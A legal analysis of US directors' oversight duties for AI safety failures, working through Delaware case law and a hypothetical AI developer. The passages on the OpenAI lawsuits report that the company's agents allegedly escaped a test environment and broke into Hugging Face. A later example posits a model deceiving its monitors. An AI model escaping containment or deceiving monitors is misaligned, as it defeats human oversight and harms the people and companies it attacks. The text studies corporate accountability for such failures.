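# Board oversight duties for AI safety failures in founder-controlled companies

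## What directors owe, to whom, and who can enforce it

Under the oversight duty in United States corporate law, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's major risks to the board, and they must act on what it reports. Lawyers usually call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about payments to doctors. Shareholders have since used it to sue directors over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Walmart's part in the opioid crisis and Facebook's handling of user data. Shapira (2025) observed in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that virtually every corporate fiasco now brings such a suit.

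Whether the duty of oversight covers the safety of AI models is an open question. As of mid-2026, practitioners knew of no final Delaware decision applying it to a failure of AI governance, so any answer has to draw on cases about aircraft, food, drugs and privacy. Delaware matters because a company's state of incorporation sets the rules on its directors' duties, and a large share of big American companies incorporate there. The state's Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, hears the suits, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

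### The board and the people who elect it

Shareholders provide a corporation's capital but do not run it. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. The board sets long-term plans, hires and fires top executives, and leaves nearly everything else to officers and employees. It acts by majority vote, may delegate work to committees, and may rely in good faith on what officers and outside experts tell it.

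Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Unless a company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise, the Delaware Code gives each share one vote, and the nominees with the most votes win. Under that default, an unopposed candidate needs only one vote, but The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026) reported that nearly 66% of the companies in the S&P 1500 share index require some form of majority vote in uncontested elections. Whoever holds most of the votes can usually also remove directors, with or without a reason.

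Wrenmoor AI, a hypothetical Delaware company, trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its founder and chief executive, Nora Teague, owns 15% of the equity. Her shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so she casts about 64% of the votes. The board has nine members: Teague, her head of research and seven outsiders. Wrenmoor is founder-controlled, meaning its founder has enough votes to decide most shareholder questions, regardless of her share of the equity. Teague can elect all nine directors even if every other shareholder votes against her. The figures are close to Meta's. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) described a nine-member board and a founder with majority control on 13.6% of the equity.

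### Care, loyalty and the protections around them

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care covers how they inform themselves and make decisions. They should critically read what is material to a decision, but a court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, describes gross negligence as a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The duty of loyalty covers whose interests directors serve. A Wrenmoor director who steers a computing contract to a firm he secretly owns breaches it. Loyalty also includes acting in good faith, so a director with no money at stake breaches it by knowingly causing the company to break the law for profit.

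Courts rarely examine the merits of what a board decides. Under the business judgment rule, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and they decide in good faith and on adequate information, a judge will not second-guess the decision, however badly it turns out. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that even a judge who thinks a decision "stupid" or "egregious" cannot hold the directors liable if they followed a rational process or honestly tried to advance the company's interests. He argued that investors who spread their money over many companies can tolerate risk in each one, and that directors who expected to be held liable for failed risks would take fewer. He also thought that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors. That last argument is much weaker at Wrenmoor, where Teague's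 votes alone decide who sits on the board.

Careless directors have a further protection, called exculpation. The Delaware Code allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for breach of duty, except in cases of disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. An exculpation clause therefore mainly covers carelessness, including gross carelessness. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* calls director exculpation "ubiquitous", and Wrenmoor's charter has the usual clause. Since August 2022, a charter can also protect some officers, though not against suits brought on the company's behalf.

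How much exculpation protects directors depends on where carelessness ends and bad faith begins. Disney shareholders, suing over the hiring and expensive departure of the company's president, Michael Ovitz, argued that grossly negligent directors had also acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2006. It held that directors act in bad faith when they intend to harm the company or consciously disregard a known duty, but that gross negligence alone is never bad faith. The court pointed out that if carelessness counted as bad faith, the exculpation statute would protect nobody.

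The business judgment rule protects Wrenmoor's directors if they considered a safety risk and chose wrongly, and the exculpation clause protects them from damages if they never looked at the risk, even through gross carelessness. A shareholder who wants damages therefore has to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, unless somebody was corrupt or otherwise self-interested.

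### How the oversight duty took shape

For decades the leading case was *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), about a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoers. A board could take this to mean that it didn't have to do anything until something looked wrong.

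Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. Federal law barred it from paying doctors for referring patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, but it paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of them prescribed its products. Prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million for distributing a growth hormone that Caremark marketed. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise, and the two sides settled. Allen had to judge how strong the shareholders' claim was in order to decide whether the settlement was fair.

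Allen thought the claim against the directors extremely weak. Lawyers had advised the board that the contracts were lawful, the company kept and regularly revised a written guide on dealing with doctors, and its outside auditor had reported no material weakness in its controls. But Allen also read *Graham* narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without timely information, and that new federal sentencing guidelines had given companies strong reasons to detect and report their own offences. Directors therefore had to try in good faith to ensure that an adequate reporting system existed. The system's level of detail was a matter for their business judgment, and only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show the lack of good faith needed for liability.

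Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. He defended the difficulty, arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards. The settlement he approved created a compliance committee and required no payment from the directors.

The opinion had two weaknesses as authority. Both sides wanted the settlement, so nobody in court had much reason to contest Allen's account of the duty. He also treated oversight as part of the duty of care, so an exculpation clause might have eliminated any damages. Justice Holland's 2006 opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter* dealt with both problems.

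That case concerned AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches. Two swindlers had run an investment fraud through accounts at one of its Tennessee branches, and the bank had failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law required. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Holland adopted Allen's standard but placed it under the duty of loyalty. He reasoned that liability for poor oversight requires bad faith, and that a director who acts in bad faith cannot be acting loyally. Since no charter can exculpate disloyalty, directors at Wrenmoor and every other Delaware company with an exculpation clause can still be liable for breaching the oversight duty.

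Holland set out two ways to breach it:

1. The directors utterly fail to put in place any reporting system or controls.
2. The directors have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so keep themselves from learning of problems that need their attention.

Courts treat it as a form of the second breach when directors knowingly ignore a red flag, meaning a clear warning that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. To prove either breach, a shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

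A reporting system can fail badly without making the directors who tried to build it liable. AmSouth's shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the board, but argued that the board had no real controls. They lost, even though federal regulators had found the board's oversight inadequate. A consultant's report that the shareholders themselves cited described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, yearly presentations to the board and quarterly reviews by a board committee. Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

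Directors seldom write down that they are ignoring their duty, so judges infer it. Shapira found that judges consider how central the risk was to the business, how clearly earlier warnings pointed to the eventual harm, and how clear the broken legal rule was. He also counted claims against directors who knowingly approve a plan to profit by breaking the law, though he noted that this is not strictly a failure of oversight. For years, courts dismissed oversight suits so routinely that lawyers thought the doctrine had no practical force. Judges have lately let more of them proceed, but the standard for liability is no easier to meet. In August 2026, Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a suit over the door plug that blew off a Boeing jet in flight, and repeated that directors are not liable merely because a general risk came to pass.

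AI probably does not change the standard either. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argued that AI changes only how directors show good faith, through things like minutes, test records and clear routes for reporting problems upward.

### An AI safety failure at Wrenmoor

An AI safety failure is serious harm, or a near miss, caused by a model's behaviour, misuse of the model or missing safeguards. Suppose criminals use Wrenmoor's model to break into a hospital group's network, and the hospitals turn emergency patients away for three days. Wrenmoor had a safeguard that should have blocked the criminals' requests, but its testers had found before release that the safeguard was easy to get around.

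The directors' liability depends on what they knew and did before the attack. If they knew that Wrenmoor had no way of reporting safety problems to its board and left it that way, a shareholder could allege the first breach. If the test results were in their board papers and they knowingly did nothing, a shareholder could allege the second. But if they discussed the results and released the model with extra monitoring that turned out to be useless, they made a business judgment. If a manager kept the results out of a reporting system that the board had built in good faith, *Stone* points towards dismissal.

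Caremark and AmSouth had both paid heavily to settle charges that their employees broke the law. But releasing a model with a weak safeguard may not break any law, and Shapira considers it unsettled whether directors must oversee business risks as well as illegal conduct.

### To whom directors owe the duty, and who can sue

The patients turned away from those hospitals might sue Wrenmoor for negligence, but they could not sue its directors for breach of the oversight duty, because directors owe that duty to the company and its shareholders.

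A Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, tried to widen this in the case that Laster decided. He argued that because most investors hold shares in many companies, directors who serve shareholders should count the damage their company does to the rest of the economy. He pointed to press reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to mental health problems among teenagers. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company, even when the company gains by shifting costs to outsiders, as a polluting factory does. A company can write different duties into its charter, and directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people the business affects. At an ordinary company like Wrenmoor, the oversight duty covers harm to patients only to the extent that it costs Wrenmoor money through fines, settlements and lost customers.

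The loss is the company's, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Because directors are unlikely to sue themselves, courts let a shareholder bring the claim on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that judges created this right to prevent "a complete failure of justice", and it declined to give the same right to individual directors. A Wrenmoor director who loses a safety vote by eight to one cannot sue in the company's name unless she also owns shares.

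Anyone who held stock at the time of the wrong may bring a derivative suit. H2O's *DGCL § 327*, a note in an open-access law casebook, points out that Delaware sets no minimum holding. This matters at a founder-controlled company because a shareholder who could never outvote Teague can still sue her and her board. The harder requirement is that the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that it could not judge the request impartially.

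Any money recovered in an oversight suit goes to the company. After the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders brought an oversight suit that ended in a $237.5 million payment to Boeing. A similar payment would go to Wrenmoor, which Teague would still control.

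## Deciding whether model safety is a risk the board must monitor

The oversight duty leaves a board free to choose most of what it monitors. The board has less freedom over a mission-critical risk, meaning one so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Even then, shareholder lawsuits have rarely progressed far unless the company broke the law. So Wrenmoor's directors need to know how much the business depends on the safety of its models, and whether a safety failure is a legal risk (breaking the law) or a business risk (a lawful plan turning out badly).

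### How much an AI developer depends on model safety

Delaware judges have treated food safety as mission-critical for an ice-cream maker and aircraft safety as mission-critical for Boeing. Neither company could stay in business for long if people believed its main product might kill them. Wrenmoor sells only access to its models, so it has no other business to fall back on either.

The closest precedent is *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a Delaware Court of Chancery suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. Vice Chancellor Glasscock wrote that cybersecurity is mission-critical for online service providers because their customers have to share access to their own information, and the companies could not operate without that relationship. Wrenmoor's customers share even more when they let its models read their email, write their code and make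 payments. Glasscock's remark is not binding, because he did not need it to decide the case, which he dismissed. But a judge who accepted his reasoning for a maker of network-management software would find it hard to reject it for a company whose product can break into networks.

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard University's ethics centre, notes that Delaware courts have never set a clear standard for what is mission-critical. The essay suggests that AI risks could qualify where AI is the essence of a company's business, as it is at Wrenmoor. The question is harder at Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising and offer AI models among many other products. Even so, the essay interprets the case law as covering one key operation of a company that has several.

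A court could agree that model safety is mission-critical without expecting the board to monitor it in much detail. "Model safety" covers everything from rude answers to help with building weapons, and no board could follow every way users find to bypass a safeguard. Allen left a reporting system's level of detail to the directors' business judgment, and the later cases have not changed that.

### Citigroup, Clovis and SolarWinds

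Citigroup's shareholders sued the bank's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. They alleged that the directors had consciously disregarded their duties and let the bank take on far too much of this risk. Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, called this "a bit of a twist" on the usual oversight claim. Earlier shareholders had complained that employees broke the law, whereas Citigroup's complained about a bad investment. Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), a law firm's note on the ruling, the only surviving claim concerned a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive.

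Chandler's main reason was that a court would find it "almost impossible" to look back at a loss and work out whether directors had weighed the risk properly. He also shared Allen's worry that liability would make directors too cautious.

Lawyers disagreed about how much of the duty remained. Gentile and Christensen (2009), of a Delaware firm that often defends directors, wrote that Chandler had acknowledged a duty to oversee business risk for the first time, but had made a claim under it even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim. Another law firm's summary, Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, describes the ruling as protecting directors who fail to monitor ordinary business risks "in the absence of bad faith". Under that reading, a shareholder who could prove bad faith might still win.

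Clovis Oncology had no products on the market and was testing a lung cancer drug, Roci, in a race with AstraZeneca. The trial's protocol counted a tumour's shrinkage only if a second scan confirmed it. Shareholders alleged that managers had counted unconfirmed results too, and had told the public that about 60% of patients responded. From June 2014 the directors received reports that showed what the managers were doing. One presentation to them marked Roci's response rate "Unconfirmed". When Clovis announced in November 2015 that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%, its shares fell 70%, losing more than $1 billion in value.

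In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) let the oversight claim proceed, assuming the shareholders' allegations were true, as he had to at that stage. He distinguished the business risk "inherent in its business plan" from the risk of breaking positive law (binding rules such as statutes and regulations). Boards have wide discretion over business risk, but he wrote that they must oversee legal compliance more rigorously when outside regulations govern a mission-critical operation. Federal rules tied approval of Clovis's drug Roci to the trial protocol, so ignoring breaches of the protocol meant ignoring breaches of the law. If Roci had failed to shrink tumours in an honest trial, shareholders would have lost just as much money but had no claim.

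The SolarWinds case concerned a mission-critical risk at a company that had broken no law. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's main product, affecting up to 18,000 customers, and the shares lost almost 40% of their value. In the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, and one committee heard a single briefing on it. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123", although nobody alleged that the directors knew.

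Glasscock dismissed the suit. The directors had at least a minimal reporting system, and they had received no warning so clear that ignoring it would suggest bad faith. The shareholders also had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law. They pointed to guidance on cybersecurity disclosure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies, and to a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on how a company must manage cybersecurity. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling for the reasons he gave (*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, 2023).

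He observed that no Delaware case had "imposed oversight liability based solely on failure to monitor business risk", but he thought it possible to "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to such liability. He also doubted whether a crime by outsiders is closely enough connected to the board for directors to be liable, drawing on a 2021 ruling about a hack at the hotel company Marriott. The judge in that case had called Marriott the victim of an illegal act, not its perpetrator.

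### Why it matters whether a law was broken

The distinction between dangers that a statute covers and those it doesn't is easier to justify as a matter of proof than as a limit on the duty of loyalty. A board that knowingly ignores a threat to the company's survival betrays its shareholders whether or not the threat is illegal. But bad faith can mean consciously disregarding a known duty, and a statute gives directors such a duty, often with a deadline. Without a statute, a shareholder has to show in some other way that the directors knew they were doing wrong and did not merely think the risk worth taking.

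Glasscock never described his extreme case, but the following could be one. Suppose no safety statute applies to Wrenmoor, and its directors hear that the next model could probably disable a national payment system. With a share sale a month away, they order the staff to stop sending them test results so that nobody can later prove what they knew. They have broken no safety rule, but they have deliberately avoided learning more about a danger that could ruin the company. If a claim that directors failed to monitor business risk can ever succeed, it should succeed on these facts.

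The Harvard University essay instead treats Glasscock's extreme hypothetical as part of the test for what is mission-critical, and suggests that AI might meet it because its potential harms are so large. This misreads Glasscock, who was describing extreme bad faith by directors. A huge disaster does not prove that anyone on the board was disloyal.

### Laws that could make model safety a legal risk

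SolarWinds' shareholders had only guidance to rely on, but shareholders of a large AI developer can also cite laws that legislators have since passed specifically about advanced models, and older laws that state attorneys general have started to use against AI companies.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Start date and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the framework duty covers only those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
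| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based; the strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; for systemic-risk models, also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Duties began on August 2, 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine on August 2, 2026; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |
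| State consumer-protection law | Companies that do business with a state's residents | Avoid unfair and deceptive practices, such as misleading claims about safety | In force for decades; California and Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 |
| Product liability law | Makers and sellers of defective products | Compensate people whom the defects injure | In the US, courts are still working out when software counts as a product; a new EU directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

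Suppose Wrenmoor had $2 billion in revenue last year and its models are above both computing thresholds. Under SB 53, it must explain in its framework how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it protects its models from theft, and who in the company makes sure all this happens. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether it is following the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

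SB 53 still leaves much of model safety to the company. It does not prohibit Wrenmoor from releasing a dangerous model. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A three-day shutdown at one hospital group might well fall below that threshold. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires a company whose model has systemic risk to reduce that risk as well as describe it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Delaware's definition of bad faith refers to "applicable positive law" without limiting it to American statutes, although no Delaware court has decided whether it covers the AI Act.

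The suits against OpenAI show how older laws can apply to AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

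Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion lasting two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers harm to rights the whole community shares. He wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices. For a company whose whole business is AI, such orders could cost far more than the penalties. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents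 it knew of.

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The suit accuses them of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. One defendant, OpenAI Group, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's complaint, so its directors owe the oversight duty. These claims are allegations, and neither suit is against the directors for poor oversight.

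Some of these claims would help a shareholder more than others. If Wrenmoor tells customers that a safeguard works when its own tests show otherwise, it may be breaking a consumer statute. That would resemble *Clovis*, in which the directors allegedly let the company mislead regulators and investors about test results. Negligence and strict liability claims would help less. A company that loses such a case must pay compensation, but it may not have violated any statute or regulation, and Delaware judges could treat the payment as a cost of doing business.

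Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, take a stricter view of directors. They argue that a company cannot escape liability by calling an AI agent unpredictable, because liability depends only on whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. They conclude that no responsible director could approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. They add that under the new EU directive, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. All this could make AI companies liable more often, but much of the argument rests on negligence, which an exculpation clause covers.

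The state statutes could also stop applying. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had passed no general override by early December 2026. If Congress passed one without imposing a similar duty, a breach of Wrenmoor's framework would again be mainly a business risk. An override aimed at AI statutes might leave general consumer law in place. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it is closer to the stock exchange's guide in *SolarWinds* than to a statute.

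### When a company must follow its own safety framework

AI developers were publishing frontier safety frameworks before any statute required them. These frameworks set rules for testing a developer's most capable models and deciding when to hold one back. At that time, a director could see a breach as a violation of company policy that was embarrassing but legal. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a shareholder can argue that Wrenmoor violates state law when it breaks its own rules.

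*Clovis* supports that argument. Clovis chose its own trial protocol, partly so that investors would trust the results. Once federal regulators had accepted the protocol, the company could not depart from it without risking the drug's approval. Slights counted violations of "both internal clinical trial protocols and associated FDA regulations" against the directors. A company's own rules can therefore matter in an oversight suit, at least when the law requires the company to follow them. SB 53 is also binding, whereas Glasscock objected that the guidance in *SolarWinds* was not.

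Directors would answer that Wrenmoor's situation differs from Clovis's. Regulators had to agree to Clovis's protocol and could keep its drug off the market. No official approves Wrenmoor's framework, and Wrenmoor can rewrite it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. On this view, the framework records the company's business judgments, and SB 53 merely makes the company disclose them. Many promises in such a document may also be too vague to enforce. A judge would struggle to say when a company had failed to apply "appropriate" safeguards, and company lawyers will write vaguer promises if courts punish companies for breaking precise ones.

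The shareholder has the better argument about disclosure, because California's legislators chose to require companies to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. The point about vagueness is stronger, but it bears on whether Wrenmoor broke its framework in a particular case and doesn't justify ignoring a clear breach. If Wrenmoor promises an outside test before every major release and then skips one, a court could identify the violation without judging whether the model was safe. If Wrenmoor has the test done and decides that the results are good enough, a court would probably leave that decision to the company.

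SB 53 does not require smaller developers to publish a framework. If a company with $300 million in revenue publishes one voluntarily and then ignores it, a shareholder would probably have to argue that the company deceived its customers.

### Which failures the duty would probably reach

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, expect Delaware judges to apply the existing standard to AI, but warn that opaque models make problems harder to monitor and to diagnose afterwards. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, also expects the existing standard to apply, and adds that courts will ask whether directors made a genuine effort to supervise, and will not evaluate the algorithms themselves. He is mainly concerned with companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance, which is quite different from building the models.

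Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies that use AI, says regulation is too fractured to give boards a baseline. Directors who meet the rules for audit committees can be fairly sure they won't be accused of an utter failure of oversight, but they have no similar assurance for AI. SB 53 now gives large developers something closer to a baseline. Wrenmoor's board has good evidence of its good faith if it makes sure the company follows the statute. If it knowingly lets the company ignore the statute, shareholders have the violation of positive law that was missing in *SolarWinds*.

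Four invented failures at Wrenmoor show how much the board's oversight duty depends on the kind of risk. In each one, the directors knew the main facts beforehand and did nothing. The failures are ordered from most to least likely to fall under the duty.

1. **A breached statutory framework.** Wrenmoor's framework requires outside experts to test each major model before release. Teague skips the test to beat a rival to market, and the model then helps to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Wrenmoor has broken a specific legal duty on a mission-critical matter, and the directors knew. This is the closest of the four to *Clovis*. Their best defence would be that the test would not have caught the problem.

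2. **A late incident report.** Wrenmoor discovers that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that SB 53 requires it to report within 15 days. It reports after 60. The deadline is clear, so the duty probably covers the failure. But if the delay did no further harm, Wrenmoor has lost little more than a penalty of up to $1 million, and few shareholders would find that worth a lawsuit. A long series of late reports would make a stronger case, as would a delay that allowed the same failure to happen again.

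3. **A lawful but reckless release.** Wrenmoor runs every test in its framework, reports everything it must and says nothing misleading. It then releases the model against the advice of its own safety staff, with disastrous results. If the directors honestly believed that the release would benefit the company, they made a business decision, and *Citigroup* protects them. To win, a shareholder would need evidence of the kind of bad faith that Glasscock had in mind.

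4. **A hack by a user.** Criminals use Wrenmoor's model to attack the hospital group, and Wrenmoor has broken no law. Both of Glasscock's doubts now apply, since this is a business risk and outsiders committed the crime. In the reckless release, the company's own choice at least led directly to the harm.

The hospital attack could rank much higher if the facts were different. If Wrenmoor's framework had required it to fix the weak safeguard before release, the attack would belong with the first failure. If Wrenmoor had advertised the safeguard as reliable, a shareholder could point to consumer law. And if Wrenmoor's own agents had broken into the hospitals during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the directors could not blame an outside criminal.

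## Setting up a reporting system that reaches the board

Wrenmoor's directors knew the facts in all four of those examples. Two rulings, one about contaminated ice cream and one about the Boeing 737 MAX, show what judges look for when nobody told the board. In both cases the shareholders' claims survived a motion to dismiss, but neither ruling found any director liable.

### What Blue Bell's board lacked

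Blue Bell Creameries of Brenham, Texas, made little besides ice cream, and three generations of the Kruse family had managed it. From 2009 to 2013, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems at its plants, such as condensation dripping into cartons. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers received these results but, according to the shareholder who later sued, the board never saw them. Sanitation appears once in the board's 2014 minutes, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit "went well".

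On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but did not discuss the finding until February 25, after a limited recall had begun, and even then it left the response to management. Eight people fell ill and three of them died. Blue Bell recalled everything it made, shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its shareholders.

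The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholder's suit. In its view, he was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, and the oversight duty doesn't cover that. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, agreed that judges should not grade a board's system after the fact, but he found no sign that this board had one. Company records supported the following allegations:

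- No board committee dealt with food safety.
- No rule required managers to keep the board informed about it.
- The board had no schedule for discussing it and did not discuss it regularly.
- Managers gave the board some good news about food safety but withheld important reports that were much worse.

The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and regular government inspections. Strine replied that these showed only that managers were following routine rules "in a nominal way". The directors also pointed out that managers briefed them on operations. Strine thought managers probably do so at every board meeting of every company. If such briefings were enough, he reasoned, the oversight duty would be a "chimera".

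Like Allen, he left the design of the reporting system to directors and asked only that they "try" to put a reasonable one in place for the company's central compliance risks. He noted that shareholders usually lose when a company has a relevant committee, a regular reporting rule or outside monitors. Blue Bell's shareholder won only the right to discovery, which let him demand evidence from the other side.

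### What Boeing's board lacked

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus. The new plane's larger engines tended to tilt its nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor of a type known to fail, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. It caused a Lion Air crash in October 2018 that killed 189 people and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 that killed 157.

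Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found the shareholders' allegations "remarkably similar" to those against Blue Bell. None of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw "risk", but it concentrated on finance and production. Three people who attended the 2011 meeting where the board approved the 737 MAX recalled that no director asked whether larger engines would affect safety. Employees could raise concerns with an internal safety review board, but mid-level managers ran it and it had no link to the directors. In 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory warned that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but neither his warning nor other employees' complaints reached the directors.

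The directors showed little more interest after the first crash. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to them. Their first call about it was optional, and they kept no minutes. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they formally postponed any investigation. Zurn held that these facts supported a second claim, that the board had ignored a red flag.

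Strine had inferred bad faith from what Blue Bell's board failed to do. Zurn drew the same inference about Boeing's board, and she also had the directors' own statements as evidence. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded the lead director, David Calhoun, that board meetings at Medtronic, where both had been directors, used to begin with product safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. Neither was true, and Zurn took the false statements as evidence that he knew what the board should have done.

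Collins's email is weaker evidence than Zurn made it. Bad faith depends on what directors knew at the time, and Collins wrote the email after both crashes, when the board's neglect of safety was obvious. But the two men had known Medtronic's practice before the crashes, so they could hardly claim they had never thought of such a system.

Both judges relied on the detailed federal safety rules in these industries, so their rulings are a weaker guide to the parts of model safety that no law covers.

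### The system Boeing adopted

Boeing's shareholders never had to prove their case at trial, because the two sides reached a settlement two months after the ruling. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reported that people familiar with the talks did not expect the directors to admit wrongdoing. Besides the $237.5 million payment, the settlement set out how Boeing's board would oversee safety:

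- A committee of independent directors would oversee the safety of Boeing's products, from design to maintenance. The board had already created it in August 2019.
- At least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety.
- The chief executive could no longer chair the board.
- The chief safety officer and the chief compliance officer would have to report to the safety committee, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the shareholders' law firms.
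- For five years, an ombudsperson would take safety concerns from employees. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* described this person as a neutral party for staff who fear retaliation.

Zurn's 2026 opinion dismissing the door-plug suit describes how the system worked in practice. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received a register of safety risks, reports on how the safety system was developing, and special reports on problems such as repeated repairs. It also received reports on incidents involving aircraft in service. These incident reports were meant to reach directors "within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable" after Boeing learned of a significant event. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

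### What AI developers have promised

Few AI developers have publicly committed to anything similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

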